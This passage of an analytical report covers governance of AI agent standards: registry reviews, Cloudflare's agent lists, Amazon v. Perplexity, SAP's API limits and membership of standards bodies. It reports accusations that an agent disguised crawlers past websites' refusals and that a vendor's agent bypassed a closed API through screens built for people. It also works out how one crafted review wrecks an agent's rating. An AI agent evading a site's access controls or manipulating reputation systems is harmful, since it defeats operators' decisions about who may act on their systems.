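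Since nobody can expel a bad agent, clients must rely on reviews to avoid it. An intermediate draft published by Ethereum accepted a review only if the agent had signed permission for it, which a dishonest agent could withhold from an unhappy client. The deployed version lets anyone except the agent's owner and operators post a review. Xiong and colleagues found that between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, had wallets with a shared source of funds, though this doesn't prove that one person controlled them. At least 98.7% of the reviews on each network included no evidence of a payment or task.

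Reviews are also easy to use as a weapon. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, a single new review can move the average to any target *t* if its value is

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, so a single review with a score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Posting a review on the cheapest network cost a median of $0.0027. The attack affects only people who count the attacker's review, and the specification warns people to choose which reviewers to trust. Few will choose for themselves, so whoever compiles a popular list of trusted reviewers will run a new control point.

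### The dispute over Cloudflare

Roughly 20% of websites use Cloudflare, according to *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (Hogg and Hwang, 2025). In August 2025, Cloudflare removed the AI search firm Perplexity from its list of verified bots and accused it of disguising its crawlers to get past websites that had refused them. Perplexity replied that its software was fetching pages to answer users' questions, not crawling, and that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it.

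Later that month, Cloudflare introduced a separate list of "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* says that an agent on the list must generally act for individual users and comply with Cloudflare's policy, and that its platform must sign its requests. ChatGPT's agent was among the first four partners. Anyone can view the list, and Cloudflare planned to let its larger customers set their own rules for the agents on it.

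Cloudflare says in its defense that its customers asked for this. They wanted to admit useful agents and block abusive ones, and a small shop can't investigate thousands of agent operators. Hogg and Hwang accept that scrapers ignoring websites' instructions have raised costs for small publishers, but they object that Cloudflare updates its block list unilaterally, without public oversight, and could favor its partners. They were writing about crawlers, before the signed-agent list existed, but that list raises the same conflict of interest because it included Cloudflare's own browsing product for agents from the first day.

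In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) supports signed requests as a standard but objects to Cloudflare's role as arbiter. Bright Data makes a similar complaint in *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many*, though it sells web data and so has a commercial interest in open access.

Hogg and Hwang would prefer to extend robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what bots may fetch. That would let more people help write the rules, but bots can ignore the file, so websites would still need someone to identify and block the bots that ignore it.

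Cloudflare has since made some concessions to its critics. In October 2025, it proposed a common format for lists of agents' keys. Anyone can compile such a list, and websites can import lists from several sources. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* reports that in 2026 Cloudflare argued that visitors should be able to prove "behavior without proving identity". The common format makes it easier for website owners to reject Cloudflare's judgment, but many will probably keep the default.

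### Competing registries, shared warnings and appeals

A website that uses three lists has to decide how many of them an agent must be on. Suppose each list wrongly includes 10% of harmful agents and omits 5% of honest ones, and these errors are independent across lists.

| An agent gets in if it is on | Harmful agents admitted | Honest agents refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any list | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| At least two lists | 2.8% | 0.7% |
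| All three lists | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring two lists works fairly well on both counts, and no list owner can admit or exclude an agent alone. Most of the benefit disappears if the lists copy each other. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry* would make alternatives easier to set up by letting anyone run a registry, including a curated one for a particular kind of agent.

Registries that compete over whom to admit can still share warnings. They could use a format that the World Wide Web Consortium standardized in 2025, in which an issuer assigns each credential a position in a long string of bits and revokes the credential by changing its bit from 0 to 1. A shop downloads the whole string, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the shop is checking. The shortest permitted string has 131,072 positions and takes up only 16 kilobytes before compression.

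Downloaded copies go out of date, however, so a canceled credential can keep working for a while, just as a revoked access token can. *ERC-8354*, a proposal for checking agents' permissions across blockchains, points out that allowing no delay would instead make checks fail whenever a copy fell behind.

Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. Many mail servers reject messages from senders listed by Spamhaus, a nonprofit. In 2006 the marketing company e360 sued Spamhaus over its listing and won $11.7 million after Spamhaus stopped defending the case, but an appeals court cut the award to $3 in 2011. A business that depends on its agent can't wait five years for an answer, so operators of similar lists for agents would need their own, much faster appeal process.

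Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a large online platform that suspends a user's account must give reasons, accept complaints for at least six months and involve qualified staff in deciding them. This right probably wouldn't cover the operator of a blocked agent, who usually has no account with the traffic filter, but registries could adopt the same rule. They could block a dangerous agent immediately and have a person review the decision afterward. Unlike purchases, contested exclusions should be rare enough for someone to read each one.

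## Whether adaptable agents make standards easier to replace

Economists developed their theories of lock-in when people had to rewrite software by hand. An AI agent can read the documentation for an unfamiliar system and write the connecting code itself, or click through the website as a person would. If agents make a standard easy to leave, its early rules about human approval, good or bad, will matter less.

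### The case that agents end lock-in

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. The machine-learning conference ICML listed the paper as a position paper in 2026. It builds on Katz and Shapiro's work on why firms with large networks resist compatibility. A dominant platform can keep its users by making their data hard to move, and a small competitor often can't afford to build and maintain connections that the platform doesn't want.

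They first observe that agents greatly reduce the work of connecting to an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that a service offers to other software. As evidence, they cite research systems such as RestGPT, which reads a description of a web service and writes code to call it and convert the results. Another, Gorilla, looks up current documentation, so it keeps working when the commands change.

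The other observation is that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any computer interaction available to a human. Agents that alternate between reasoning and acting did much better than earlier methods on standard tests of web navigation, and AI models were getting better at solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out. A company therefore gains little by withholding its API, because agents can use the screens it built for people. Marro and Torr conclude that interoperability is becoming cheap and "effectively unavoidable".

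The evidence that agents can connect services cheaply has become much stronger since Marro and Torr wrote. Their claim that agents can use interfaces designed for humans is harder to test, because any failure could mean only that the agent wasn't advanced enough. The claim also concerns what an agent can do, not whether a website's owner will detect and block it. Marro and Torr acknowledge such defenses, including a Cloudflare system that leads suspected crawlers through pages of nonsense. They also accept that agents should respect the same fees, rate limits and contracts as human developers, which considerably weakens their claim that interoperability is "unavoidable". A platform that can set those terms can still make it expensive to leave.

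### Protocols that agents negotiate

A year earlier, *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa et al., 2024) had gone further with Agora, a system in which agents create protocols as they need them. Two agents that have never dealt with each other begin in ordinary language. If they expect to repeat the exchange, they negotiate a protocol document that describes the messages in plain text, and each can write a short program to handle its own side. Later messages include the document's hash, which the receiver uses to choose the right program, so neither agent has to call a language model. Other agents can download and use the document, and no central body has to assign it a name.

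In one demonstration, a tour company's agent asked a weather service's agent for forecasts. They agreed that a request would contain a place and a date, and that a reply would contain the temperature, the rainfall and one of four descriptions such as "cloudy". Negotiating this protocol and writing the programs for it cost $0.043. Each exchange in ordinary language had cost $0.020 on average, so the protocol paid for itself by the third use.

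In a larger demonstration with 100 agents and 1,000 simulated requests, communicating in ordinary language cost $36.23, about 4.7 times as much as the $7.67 it cost with Agora. The agents ran on 2024 models such as GPT-4o, so the ratio is more informative now than the prices.

Researchers still discuss Agora. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) describes it, and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares it with MCP, A2A and the Agent Network Protocol. But the large AI and software companies adopted MCP and A2A, whose specifications people write and revise. One likely reason is that a negotiated format solves only part of the problem. Two agents can agree within seconds on how to write an order, but the seller still won't know whether the buyer will pay.

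Marro and colleagues stress that the weather agents settled everything without human involvement. That is harmless for a forecast, but if agents negotiated payment formats the same way, regulators and consumer groups would have no drafting stage at which to ask for an approval field, and agents trying to keep messages cheap would have a reason to leave it out. Agora lets a receiver reject any protocol it doesn't support, so a bank could still insist on an approval field, but the field would then depend on the bank refusing protocols that lack one.

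### Translation gets much cheaper

Leaving a standard requires translation, coordination and new trust, and agents affect the three very differently. The best recent evidence on translation comes from hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reported in October that they were now using AI to do it, and that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had also appeared. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

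TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that decompilation suits AI agents because software can automatically check the result against the original. An agent can similarly check code that connects two protocols by sending test messages and seeing whether the other system accepts them. Rewriting a company's software for a new protocol should therefore become much cheaper too.

An accepted message can still be wrong, though. Marro and Torr warn that agents may invent a correspondence between two fields or omit an important one, silently corrupting data. A test that checks only whether a payment goes through won't detect that the name of the person who approved it has been lost.

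Keeping up with a changing standard still takes work. The business software company SAP (2026) advertises a managed gateway for MCP in a presentation on its API policy, arguing in part that customers who run their own servers have to follow the specification closely and plan for upgrades.

### Coordination falls less

In the earlier example of 10,000 businesses, each business gets 18 points from protocol A, 8 from its design and 10 from its network. Protocol B, which has an accountability hook, has a design worth 10 points, but a business that switches to it alone loses the 10 points from A's network.

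Now suppose an agent can translate between the two protocols, at a cost of 1 point to any business that moves. A business that moves alone keeps its access to everyone on A, so it gets

10 + 10 − 1 = 19

This is more than 18, so the business doesn't have to wait for the others.

But that result assumes the hook works even when the other party uses A, which has no field for the approving person. If the hook helps only in dealings with other users of B, and *s* is the share of partners who use B, the business gets

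8 + 2s + 10 − 1 = 17 + 2s

A business gains by moving to B only if *s* is more than one half. The first business to consider B would get about 17 by moving, so it would stay with A.

Translation can therefore remove the coordination problem for improvements that benefit a business even if no one else switches, such as faster software. It helps much less when the improvement is a record that the other party has to read. To get past the halfway point, someone such as a card network or a regulator would still have to move many businesses to the new standard at the same time.

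### Trust hardly falls

Signed records are particularly hard to translate. If an agent converts a signed payment mandate into another format, the signature no longer matches. The agent could attach the original, but the bank would then need software that can also read the old format. Or the agent's operator could sign the new version with its own key, but the bank would have to trust the operator to have translated it correctly. The operator would then be another party that has to be certified or insured, or sued if the translation is wrong.

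AI can reduce some of the cost of building trust, for example by drafting contracts and testing software for a certifier. It can't issue a bank's credential or make the bank accept a loss. The following invented numbers illustrate how much the savings from AI depend on the kind of standard. They are based on the assumption that AI cuts the cost of translation by 95%, the cost of coordination by a third and the cost of trust in payments by 4%.

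| Part of the cost | Tool standard, by hand | Tool standard, with AI | Payment standard, by hand | Payment standard, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 80 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Coordination | 15 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Trust | 5 | 5 | 50 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 100 | 69 |

If a better standard were worth 50 points, businesses would now replace the tool standard but keep the payment standard. Even if translation were free, replacing the payment standard would still cost 68 points. The result doesn't depend on the exact figures, as long as translation is a small part of the cost of changing a payment standard.

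Agents can also pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, so that no bank has to trust anyone's evidence, but the buyer then usually cannot reverse the payment.

### Amazon against Perplexity

A service can also use the law against agents it can't easily keep out. The leading American case concerns the shopping assistant in Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity that runs on the user's computer. When the user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

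In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that kept Perplexity's AI shopping assistant out of its customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that order on 4 August, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which covers people who access a computer without authorization. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

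The ruling only partly supports Marro and Torr's prediction. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and the facts before them. They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and a footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. The court's reasoning also depended on the user's own computer making the connection, so an agent that runs on its maker's servers and keeps working after the user closes the app might be treated differently.

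Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

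Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalized features of Amazon's pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods.

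If Amazon is right that Muse didn't identify itself, Amazon evidently recognized it anyway, and the block is evidence that a website can keep agents out. Meta could try to make Muse harder to detect, but it would then be helping users break their contract with Amazon, which is also Meta's business partner. Small developers have less to lose, but they also have less money to spend on a lawsuit.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning treats the user as the one who acts when an agent is used. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against people who use such agents. The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation of the hacking law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But treating the user as the one who acts also identifies a person who is answerable for the agent, whatever protocol it uses.

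### SAP's limits on outside agents

Many companies keep records of their orders, suppliers and accounts in SAP's software. On 27 April 2026, SAP published a policy that lets autonomous AI agents use its APIs only through technical arrangements it has endorsed. The policy restricts large-scale copying of data in the same way. SAP cites security risks and automated AI traffic, which it says is growing several times faster than human activity.

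The newsletter writer jasonp accepts in *Dangerous interoperability* that SAP was mainly trying to manage the load on its computers, but also identifies a commercial problem for companies like it. Software companies used to offer APIs because customers who built on them became less likely to leave. Now that any customer can ask an AI model to write software, the same APIs make it easy for customers to take their data elsewhere, which may also have concerned SAP.

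Customers may still use other companies' AI platforms if those connect through an endorsed arrangement using A2A and MCP. How open this is in practice is disputed. *New SAP API Policy* (2026), a response from SAP's German-speaking user group, DSAG, called for clarification two days after the policy appeared. SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, later told Techzine that the only route for agents was A2A through Joule, SAP's AI assistant. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) reports that SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said in October that the company's agent gateway provided full interoperability. Salesforce took a more open approach in April, when it announced more than 60 new MCP tools that outside agents could call directly.

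Salesforce also demonstrated an agent that entered suppliers into SAP by itself. Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian report from October, reports Salesforce's defense that the agent used the ordinary screens and never called the restricted interfaces. Experts disagreed about whether this broke SAP's policy or fell into a gray area. The agent got around a closed API by using an interface built for people, but a company that runs its purchasing on SAP would probably want more legal certainty.

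SAP's policy also shows how adaptable agents can make a standard harder to replace. An agent may be able to work with almost any format, but it has to use A2A and MCP if a major vendor admits agents only through those two. The standards then last because of the vendor's access rules, even if the code that implements them takes almost no effort to rewrite.

### Lock-in to the agent itself

Marro and Torr warn that users may become locked in to their agents instead of to services. A company whose agent serves millions of people can bargain with the businesses that want to reach them, and it may steer users toward its commercial partners. Users could then find it hard to change the agent that chooses their shops, even though they could easily change shops.

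Memory is one reason switching agents could be hard. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, points out that an agent gradually learns its user's habits and preferences, including some they never stated. Someone who switches has to teach the new agent all of this and reconnect every app. Users may also find it harder to notice when an agent steers them than when a search engine does, because an agent often presents one recommendation instead of a page of alternatives.

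Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Position: Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that agents controlled by the dominant platforms, or by the firms trying to displace them, would probably deepen surveillance and lock-in. They want people to have "agent advocates", which users control and which protect their autonomy and choice. This would take three things:

- The public would need access to computing power and to capable AI models that the platforms don't own.
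- Open standards would have to cover safety as well as interoperability.
- Regulators would have to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, shows that part of this is technically possible. It keeps the user's memories and preferences in readable files on the user's device, along with the connections to services such as email. The user can change the underlying AI model with a one-line command and keep everything else. FitzGerald acknowledges that users take on more responsibility for security. Attackers have already used malicious add-ons to steal data from OpenClaw users.

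Translation helps here because a new AI model can easily read another model's notes. The remaining obstacles are mostly commercial. jasonp could move his instructions and MCP connections freely between several companies' models, but found that Anthropic charged more for using its models through OpenClaw than through its own apps. Meta blocked competing assistants from WhatsApp, and Italian and European competition authorities responded with interim measures. FitzGerald also proposes giving users the right to export their memories and chat histories in a standard format.

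A user-controlled agent has one clear advantage for human approval, since its maker doesn't earn a fee each time the user skips a confirmation screen. However, control also lets the user turn off every confirmation. Kapoor and colleagues' proposal would give people more power over their agents but wouldn't by itself ensure that they used it.

### Approval that survives translation

If agents can easily convert or replace a format, an accountability mechanism that exists only in that format is weak. Many website consent screens also become weak once agents can operate any interface built for people, because a click on "I agree" no longer shows that a person was there.

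| Hook | Who can enforce it | What an adaptable agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| A field for the approving person's name | Nobody, unless the receiver insists on it | Leave it out or fill it in |
| A confirmation button on a website | The website, but only by detecting agents | Click it |
| A fingerprint check on the user's phone | The bank or wallet | Ask the user |
| A credential that a service issues to approved agents | The service | Obtain one or stay out |
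| A legal rule about who bears a loss | Courts and regulators | Nothing, because the rule applies in any format |

The last three rows depend on an institution that can withhold something the agent needs or hold someone liable afterward. An agent can convert a bank's authentication request into any format, but the user must still provide a fingerprint.

But institutions use their power to refuse agents for their own purposes. A bank asks for approval when it would otherwise bear the loss from fraud. Amazon's objections to Muse included the loss of its personalized pages, which has little to do with whether the customer approved a purchase. If nobody who can refuse an agent loses money when approval is missing, easy translation between standards lets approval disappear more easily.

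When translation takes little work, a bad early decision is also easier to correct. Suppose a legislature in 2030 required the record of every payment above a certain amount to include the name of the person who approved the payment. AI agents could probably add the field to most companies' software quickly, so a vendor could no longer argue that the change would take years of programming. Banks and merchants would still have to agree on how to verify the name and who pays if it is false.

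## Who takes part in the bodies that write agent standards

Banks, merchants and software companies mostly use standards bodies to settle questions such as how to verify an approver's name. Most of these bodies let anyone read a finished specification, and some let anyone help write it, but the people who follow the work for years are usually paid by their employers to do it.

### How five bodies reach decisions

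| Body | Who can take part | What it costs | Who has the last word on a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Anyone can propose a change online, and organizations can join | Nothing to propose a change, dues for members | Each project's maintainers or steering committee |
| FIDO Alliance | Member organizations | Annual dues, highest for a board seat | The members, through working groups and the board |
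| IETF | Any individual | Nothing by email, a fee for meetings | A steering group, after rough consensus |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Member organizations and invited experts | Dues that depend on size and country, nothing for invited experts | The members review it, and a council rules on formal objections |
| EMVCo | Its owners, plus companies that pay to advise | Fees for advisers, nothing for public comments | Six card networks |

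When the Agentic AI Foundation started, its top-tier members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, but each project controls its own specification, so paying for membership doesn't by itself let a company change MCP. MCP's maintainers serve as individuals, and its lead maintainers can veto a proposal. At the Linux Foundation, by contrast, eight companies each held a seat on A2A's steering committee. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), which announced the move to the Agentic AI Foundation, has a section headed "Neutral Governance". Neutrality among software companies is valuable, but it doesn't give the people who use their agents a role in governance.

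Outsiders can attend some of MCP's meetings. Kin Lane, who writes about software interfaces, sat in on its Agents Working Group until October. Lane (2026) reports in *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* that the group became an interest group on the 16th of that month. MCP's working groups draft changes, while its interest groups only discuss problems, so a newcomer could raise human approval in the Agents group but would need another group to write the rule. That rule might fall outside the other group's remit. One MCP group's charter covers behavior where systems meet "rather than host or server implementation internals", and an approval screen is inside the host.

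The IETF has no members and takes no binding votes. A working group's chairs judge whether it has reached rough consensus, meaning the group has addressed every serious objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. In principle, one person with a good technical argument can hold up a text that a hundred others support. This makes the IETF unusually accessible to a small organization with a competent engineer.

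Each W3C member has one vote, whatever its size. In recent years a large American company has paid about $77,000 a year for membership, and a small nonprofit roughly a tenth of that. The W3C's staff have begun considering how agents should affect its work. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, a discussion paper for the consortium's annual meeting in October, Le Hegaret (2026) defines "users" as humans and proposes pairing requirements for agents with requirements for users. The paper also urges the W3C to position itself as the place where AI and web companies discuss these questions.

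American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own EMVCo. A consumer group could have commented on EMVCo's draft framework for recording what a cardholder has authorized, but only the owners can adopt or change it.

Companies can also choose among these bodies or avoid them. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006) predicts that the more attractive a technology is, the friendlier to its sponsor the chosen body will be, since users will adopt the technology anyway. A sponsor with a weaker technology needs a stricter body to vouch for it. If this holds for agents, the most popular protocols will tend to come from bodies that ask the least of their sponsors. In October, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents, were leading another effort, the Personal Agent Protocol, according to クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか MetaとSierraが主導する「Personal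 Agent Protocol」* (2026). A charity that has only just found someone to follow the IETF's work would struggle to follow this effort too.

### The IETF's agent protocol group

The IETF's attempt to form a group on agent communication shows how a provision about human involvement moves through a standards process. After side meetings in Madrid and Montreal, four engineers presented a proposal in Shenzhen in March 2026. *AI Protocols* (Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists four items in scope: invoking services, sessions between agents, limited access tokens and "Human in the Loop". The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes the session as a way to coordinate existing initiatives, and there was no plan to form a group that day.

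By July the proposal had a name, agentproto, and a draft charter in which human involvement was no longer a main item. The charter, reproduced in the slides for IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), still covered it in two places. A planned framework document would describe "confirmation and evidence requirements" for what agents do and provide a way to request confirmation before an operation. The list of excluded topics included preventing AI models from hallucinating, but made an exception for limiting the damage through "protocol-level user confirmation". The design of approval screens was out of scope.

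It makes sense for a protocol to carry the request for confirmation and the reply, and for each product's maker to design the screen. The draft also called for agents to have identities separate from their users', so that an auditor could tell whether an agent or its user had acted.

The IETF discussed the charter in Vienna on 23 July, at a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record eight polls. These six matter most to the group's future.

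| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form on this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

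Three quarters of those who said yes or no wanted a group, and more than three quarters thought its scope was wrong. People could support a group while objecting to its scope because the slides asked about a charter "based on" the draft, which left room to change it. The last two rows are more worrying if the text is meant to affect products, because more than three times as many people offered to work on the documents as offered to implement them. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already manage sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer.

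People objected to the scope's vague definition of an agent, to the word "session", and to the difficulty of passing authorization safely among many parties. The minutes record no remarks about the user-confirmation provisions. But several speakers wanted to drop the framework document or reduce it to a list of terms, and most of the charter's language on confirmation was in that document. If the group follows their advice, the confirmation requirement could disappear along with the text around it, even though nobody opposed it. Someone whose job was to protect the requirement would probably notice and ask to move it.

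Accounts conflict on whether the IETF has chartered the group. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, first says that it "was chartered with strong consensus", but later says that its charter still had to be rewritten and sent to the IETF's steering group. The minutes support the later statement, since they describe the polls as non-binding and leave consensus to the mailing list. The IETF's status page, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, lists the group as "Not chartered yet", but the page is undated, so it can't settle the matter.

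The session therefore did not charter the group, though the work continued. Hayes reported in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that a related proposal, on how software finds agents, also was not chartered in Vienna. The IETF approved that proposal within three months. Its charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), lists agentproto among the working groups the new group will coordinate with. This suggests that the IETF had formed agentproto by then or expected to, but it does not prove that agentproto's charter had been approved.

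### Who was in the room

Eight people presented the case for agentproto in Vienna. Three worked for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, China Mobile and Nokia. None came from a consumer, labor, human-rights or AI safety organization. People from such organizations may still have attended, because presenters are only a small part of a meeting and the minutes list few affiliations for those who spoke from the floor.

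Individuals did raise accountability. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would let someone designate an agent's owner for legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that the charter called for auditability but relied on credentials that expire. He argued that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent, and asked which group would work on durable ownership. The minutes record no direct answer, but they may have left out a reply, because they are still a draft, which co-chair Orie Steele compiled from notes, chat messages and slides using Anthropic's Claude Code.

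The IETF's agenda for its November session on audit trails in San Francisco set aside five minutes for the end user's case, to be presented by Jonathan Rosenberg, who had also co-proposed agentproto. An experienced engineer can describe a wrongly booked flight, but a consumer organization could have added evidence an engineer is unlikely to have, such as a file of complaints showing which records people fail to get when they ask for a refund.

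Companies hold all 22 of the top decision-making positions counted here: eight for the founding members in the Agentic AI Foundation's top tier, eight A2A steering seats at the Linux Foundation, and six for EMVCo's owners. Several companies hold more than one. The count leaves out MCP's maintainers, who serve as individuals, and the hundreds of ordinary members of these bodies, so it is a better measure of who can make decisions than of who can join the discussion.

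AI safety researchers have contributed ideas mainly through papers, such as Chan and colleagues' proposal for agent IDs. A working group can use such a paper, but nobody has to respond to it, whereas IETF chairs are supposed to make sure that a group deals with a technical objection to its draft.

### Time, money and expertise

The UN human rights office found in a 2023 report to the Human Rights Council that cost, the time required, technical complexity and a lack of transparency keep many civil-society organizations, especially those from poorer countries, out of standard-setting for digital technologies. It called for standards bodies to make participation easier.

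Reading the drafts is a substantial task in itself. The draft list for the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* has 12 related documents, some of them from July 2026. Four of them ran to 19, 27, 27 and 37 pages. At that average, all 12 would total about 330 pages, some of which overlap. Authors also revise their drafts several times a year. Version 1.3 of the web's encryption protocol went through 28 drafts in about four years, which is longer than most charitable grants last.

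Waiving meeting fees doesn't help nonprofits much. If a nonprofit pays one specialist $150,000 a year and sends them to three IETF meetings at $4,000 each, including travel, it spends $162,000, more than 90% of it on salary. A company spends as much, but it can recover the money if the standard suits its products.

Under a 2012 regulation, the European Commission pays some of these costs for organizations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in European standardization. ANEC represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation represents workers. These organizations can attend technical committees and comment on drafts, but national standards bodies cast the votes.

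Funded seats have not brought membership close to balance. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the joint committee writing standards for the EU AI Act. Of these, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society, though a head count doesn't measure influence. These seats have also had little bearing on agent protocols so far, because companies write MCP, A2A and AP2 outside the official European bodies.

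### When outsiders changed a text

In the early 2000s the IETF was designing a format for sending people's locations over the internet. John Morris of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, and the law professor Deirdre Mulligan co-wrote its requirements, published in 2004. In the resulting design, a person's location is sent together with their rules for its use, such as whether the recipient may pass it on and when to delete it. The two outsiders got these rules into the standard, a change much like adding an approval field to a payment record.

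Then the W3C wrote the interface through which websites ask a browser for a location. Supporters of the IETF design asked the W3C's group to include the privacy rules. The group declined, partly because a browser can't make a website obey them, and most websites never received the fields that Morris and Mulligan had helped design. The W3C's text did forbid browsers to send a location without the user's express permission. That rule lasted, and it was one the browser could enforce by itself, through a permission prompt that is still in use.

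Another employee of the same nonprofit, Alissa Cooper, was the lead author of the IETF's 2013 guidance on privacy in new protocols. She had moved to Cisco by the time she became chair of the IETF in 2017. Outsiders can evidently gain influence there, though they may need many years and a job at a company to do so.

ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, has taken part in the IETF since the mid-2010s. Its staff helped start the research group on human rights, and it has funded fellows to attend standards meetings. Its clearest product is RFC 8280, the list of questions that engineers are free to ignore. This work has had a modest effect on protocols but has done more to increase the number of people who know how to take part.

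The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital-rights group, had less success at the W3C. It joined in 2013, when the consortium was developing an interface for playing copy-protected video in browsers. The EFF accepted that it might not stop the interface, so as a compromise it asked members to promise not to use copyright law against people, such as security researchers, who bypassed the protection for lawful reasons. The W3C published the interface without the promise in 2017, after members voted 108 to 57 in favor, with 20 abstaining. The EFF, which had paid dues and argued for years without winning any change to the text that it considered important, resigned the same day.

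Disability organizations have done better. They have worked with companies and researchers on the W3C's accessibility guidelines since the 1990s, and governments have given the guidelines legal force. Since 2018 US federal agencies have generally had to apply them to the websites and software they build or buy. Compliance elsewhere is still poor. In 2025 the nonprofit WebAIM tested the home pages of a million popular websites and found detectable failures on almost 95% of them.

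### Would more participants help?

The best evidence suggests that companies themselves are the main cause of delay in setting standards. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked a marked slowdown in IETF standards between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would profit, which intensified as the internet became commercial. Companies that want standards quickly still reasonably worry about inviting more people to write them, because an insecure payment protocol does harm while a committee argues about improvements. A consumer advocate who wanted a new mandatory field could start a similar conflict, but advocates would have to be far more numerous to become the main cause of delay.

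A more serious problem is that participation can make a text look legitimate without changing it. A sponsor can truthfully say it consulted civil society even if it rejected every suggestion. Open rules may not even ensure that people are heard. Corinne Cath, who co-wrote RFC 8280, argued in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) that an abrasive and insular culture at the IETF keeps out people whom its rules let in. As a safeguard, a standards group could publish each outside comment with its reason for accepting or rejecting it, so that anyone could count how often comments changed the text.

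Outsiders also want different things from one another. A consumer group may want a payment record to name the person who approved it, because the name helps in a dispute. A privacy group may oppose including the name because it lets companies track people. A union might want the record to show that the employee had enough time to review the order, which neither of the other groups would think to ask for. A standards body that invites only one of these groups could write a worse rule than if it had invited none. However, engineers could satisfy most of these demands with a record that stays encrypted until there is a dispute.

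### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

Commenting on a government document costs much less than joining a consortium. In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and fund research on agent security and identity. Human control comes up in the agency's work on agent identity, but it was not a separate aim of the initiative.

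So far the initiative has mainly asked questions and given advice. It gathered comments on agent security, planned sessions on barriers to adoption in particular industries, and worked alongside NIST's identity project. That project's concept paper drew more outside comment than most working groups receive, but companies can ignore the resulting advice. Because the initiative is meant to speed adoption, it may also be reluctant to recommend steps that slow agents down.

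### Procurement, regulation and liability

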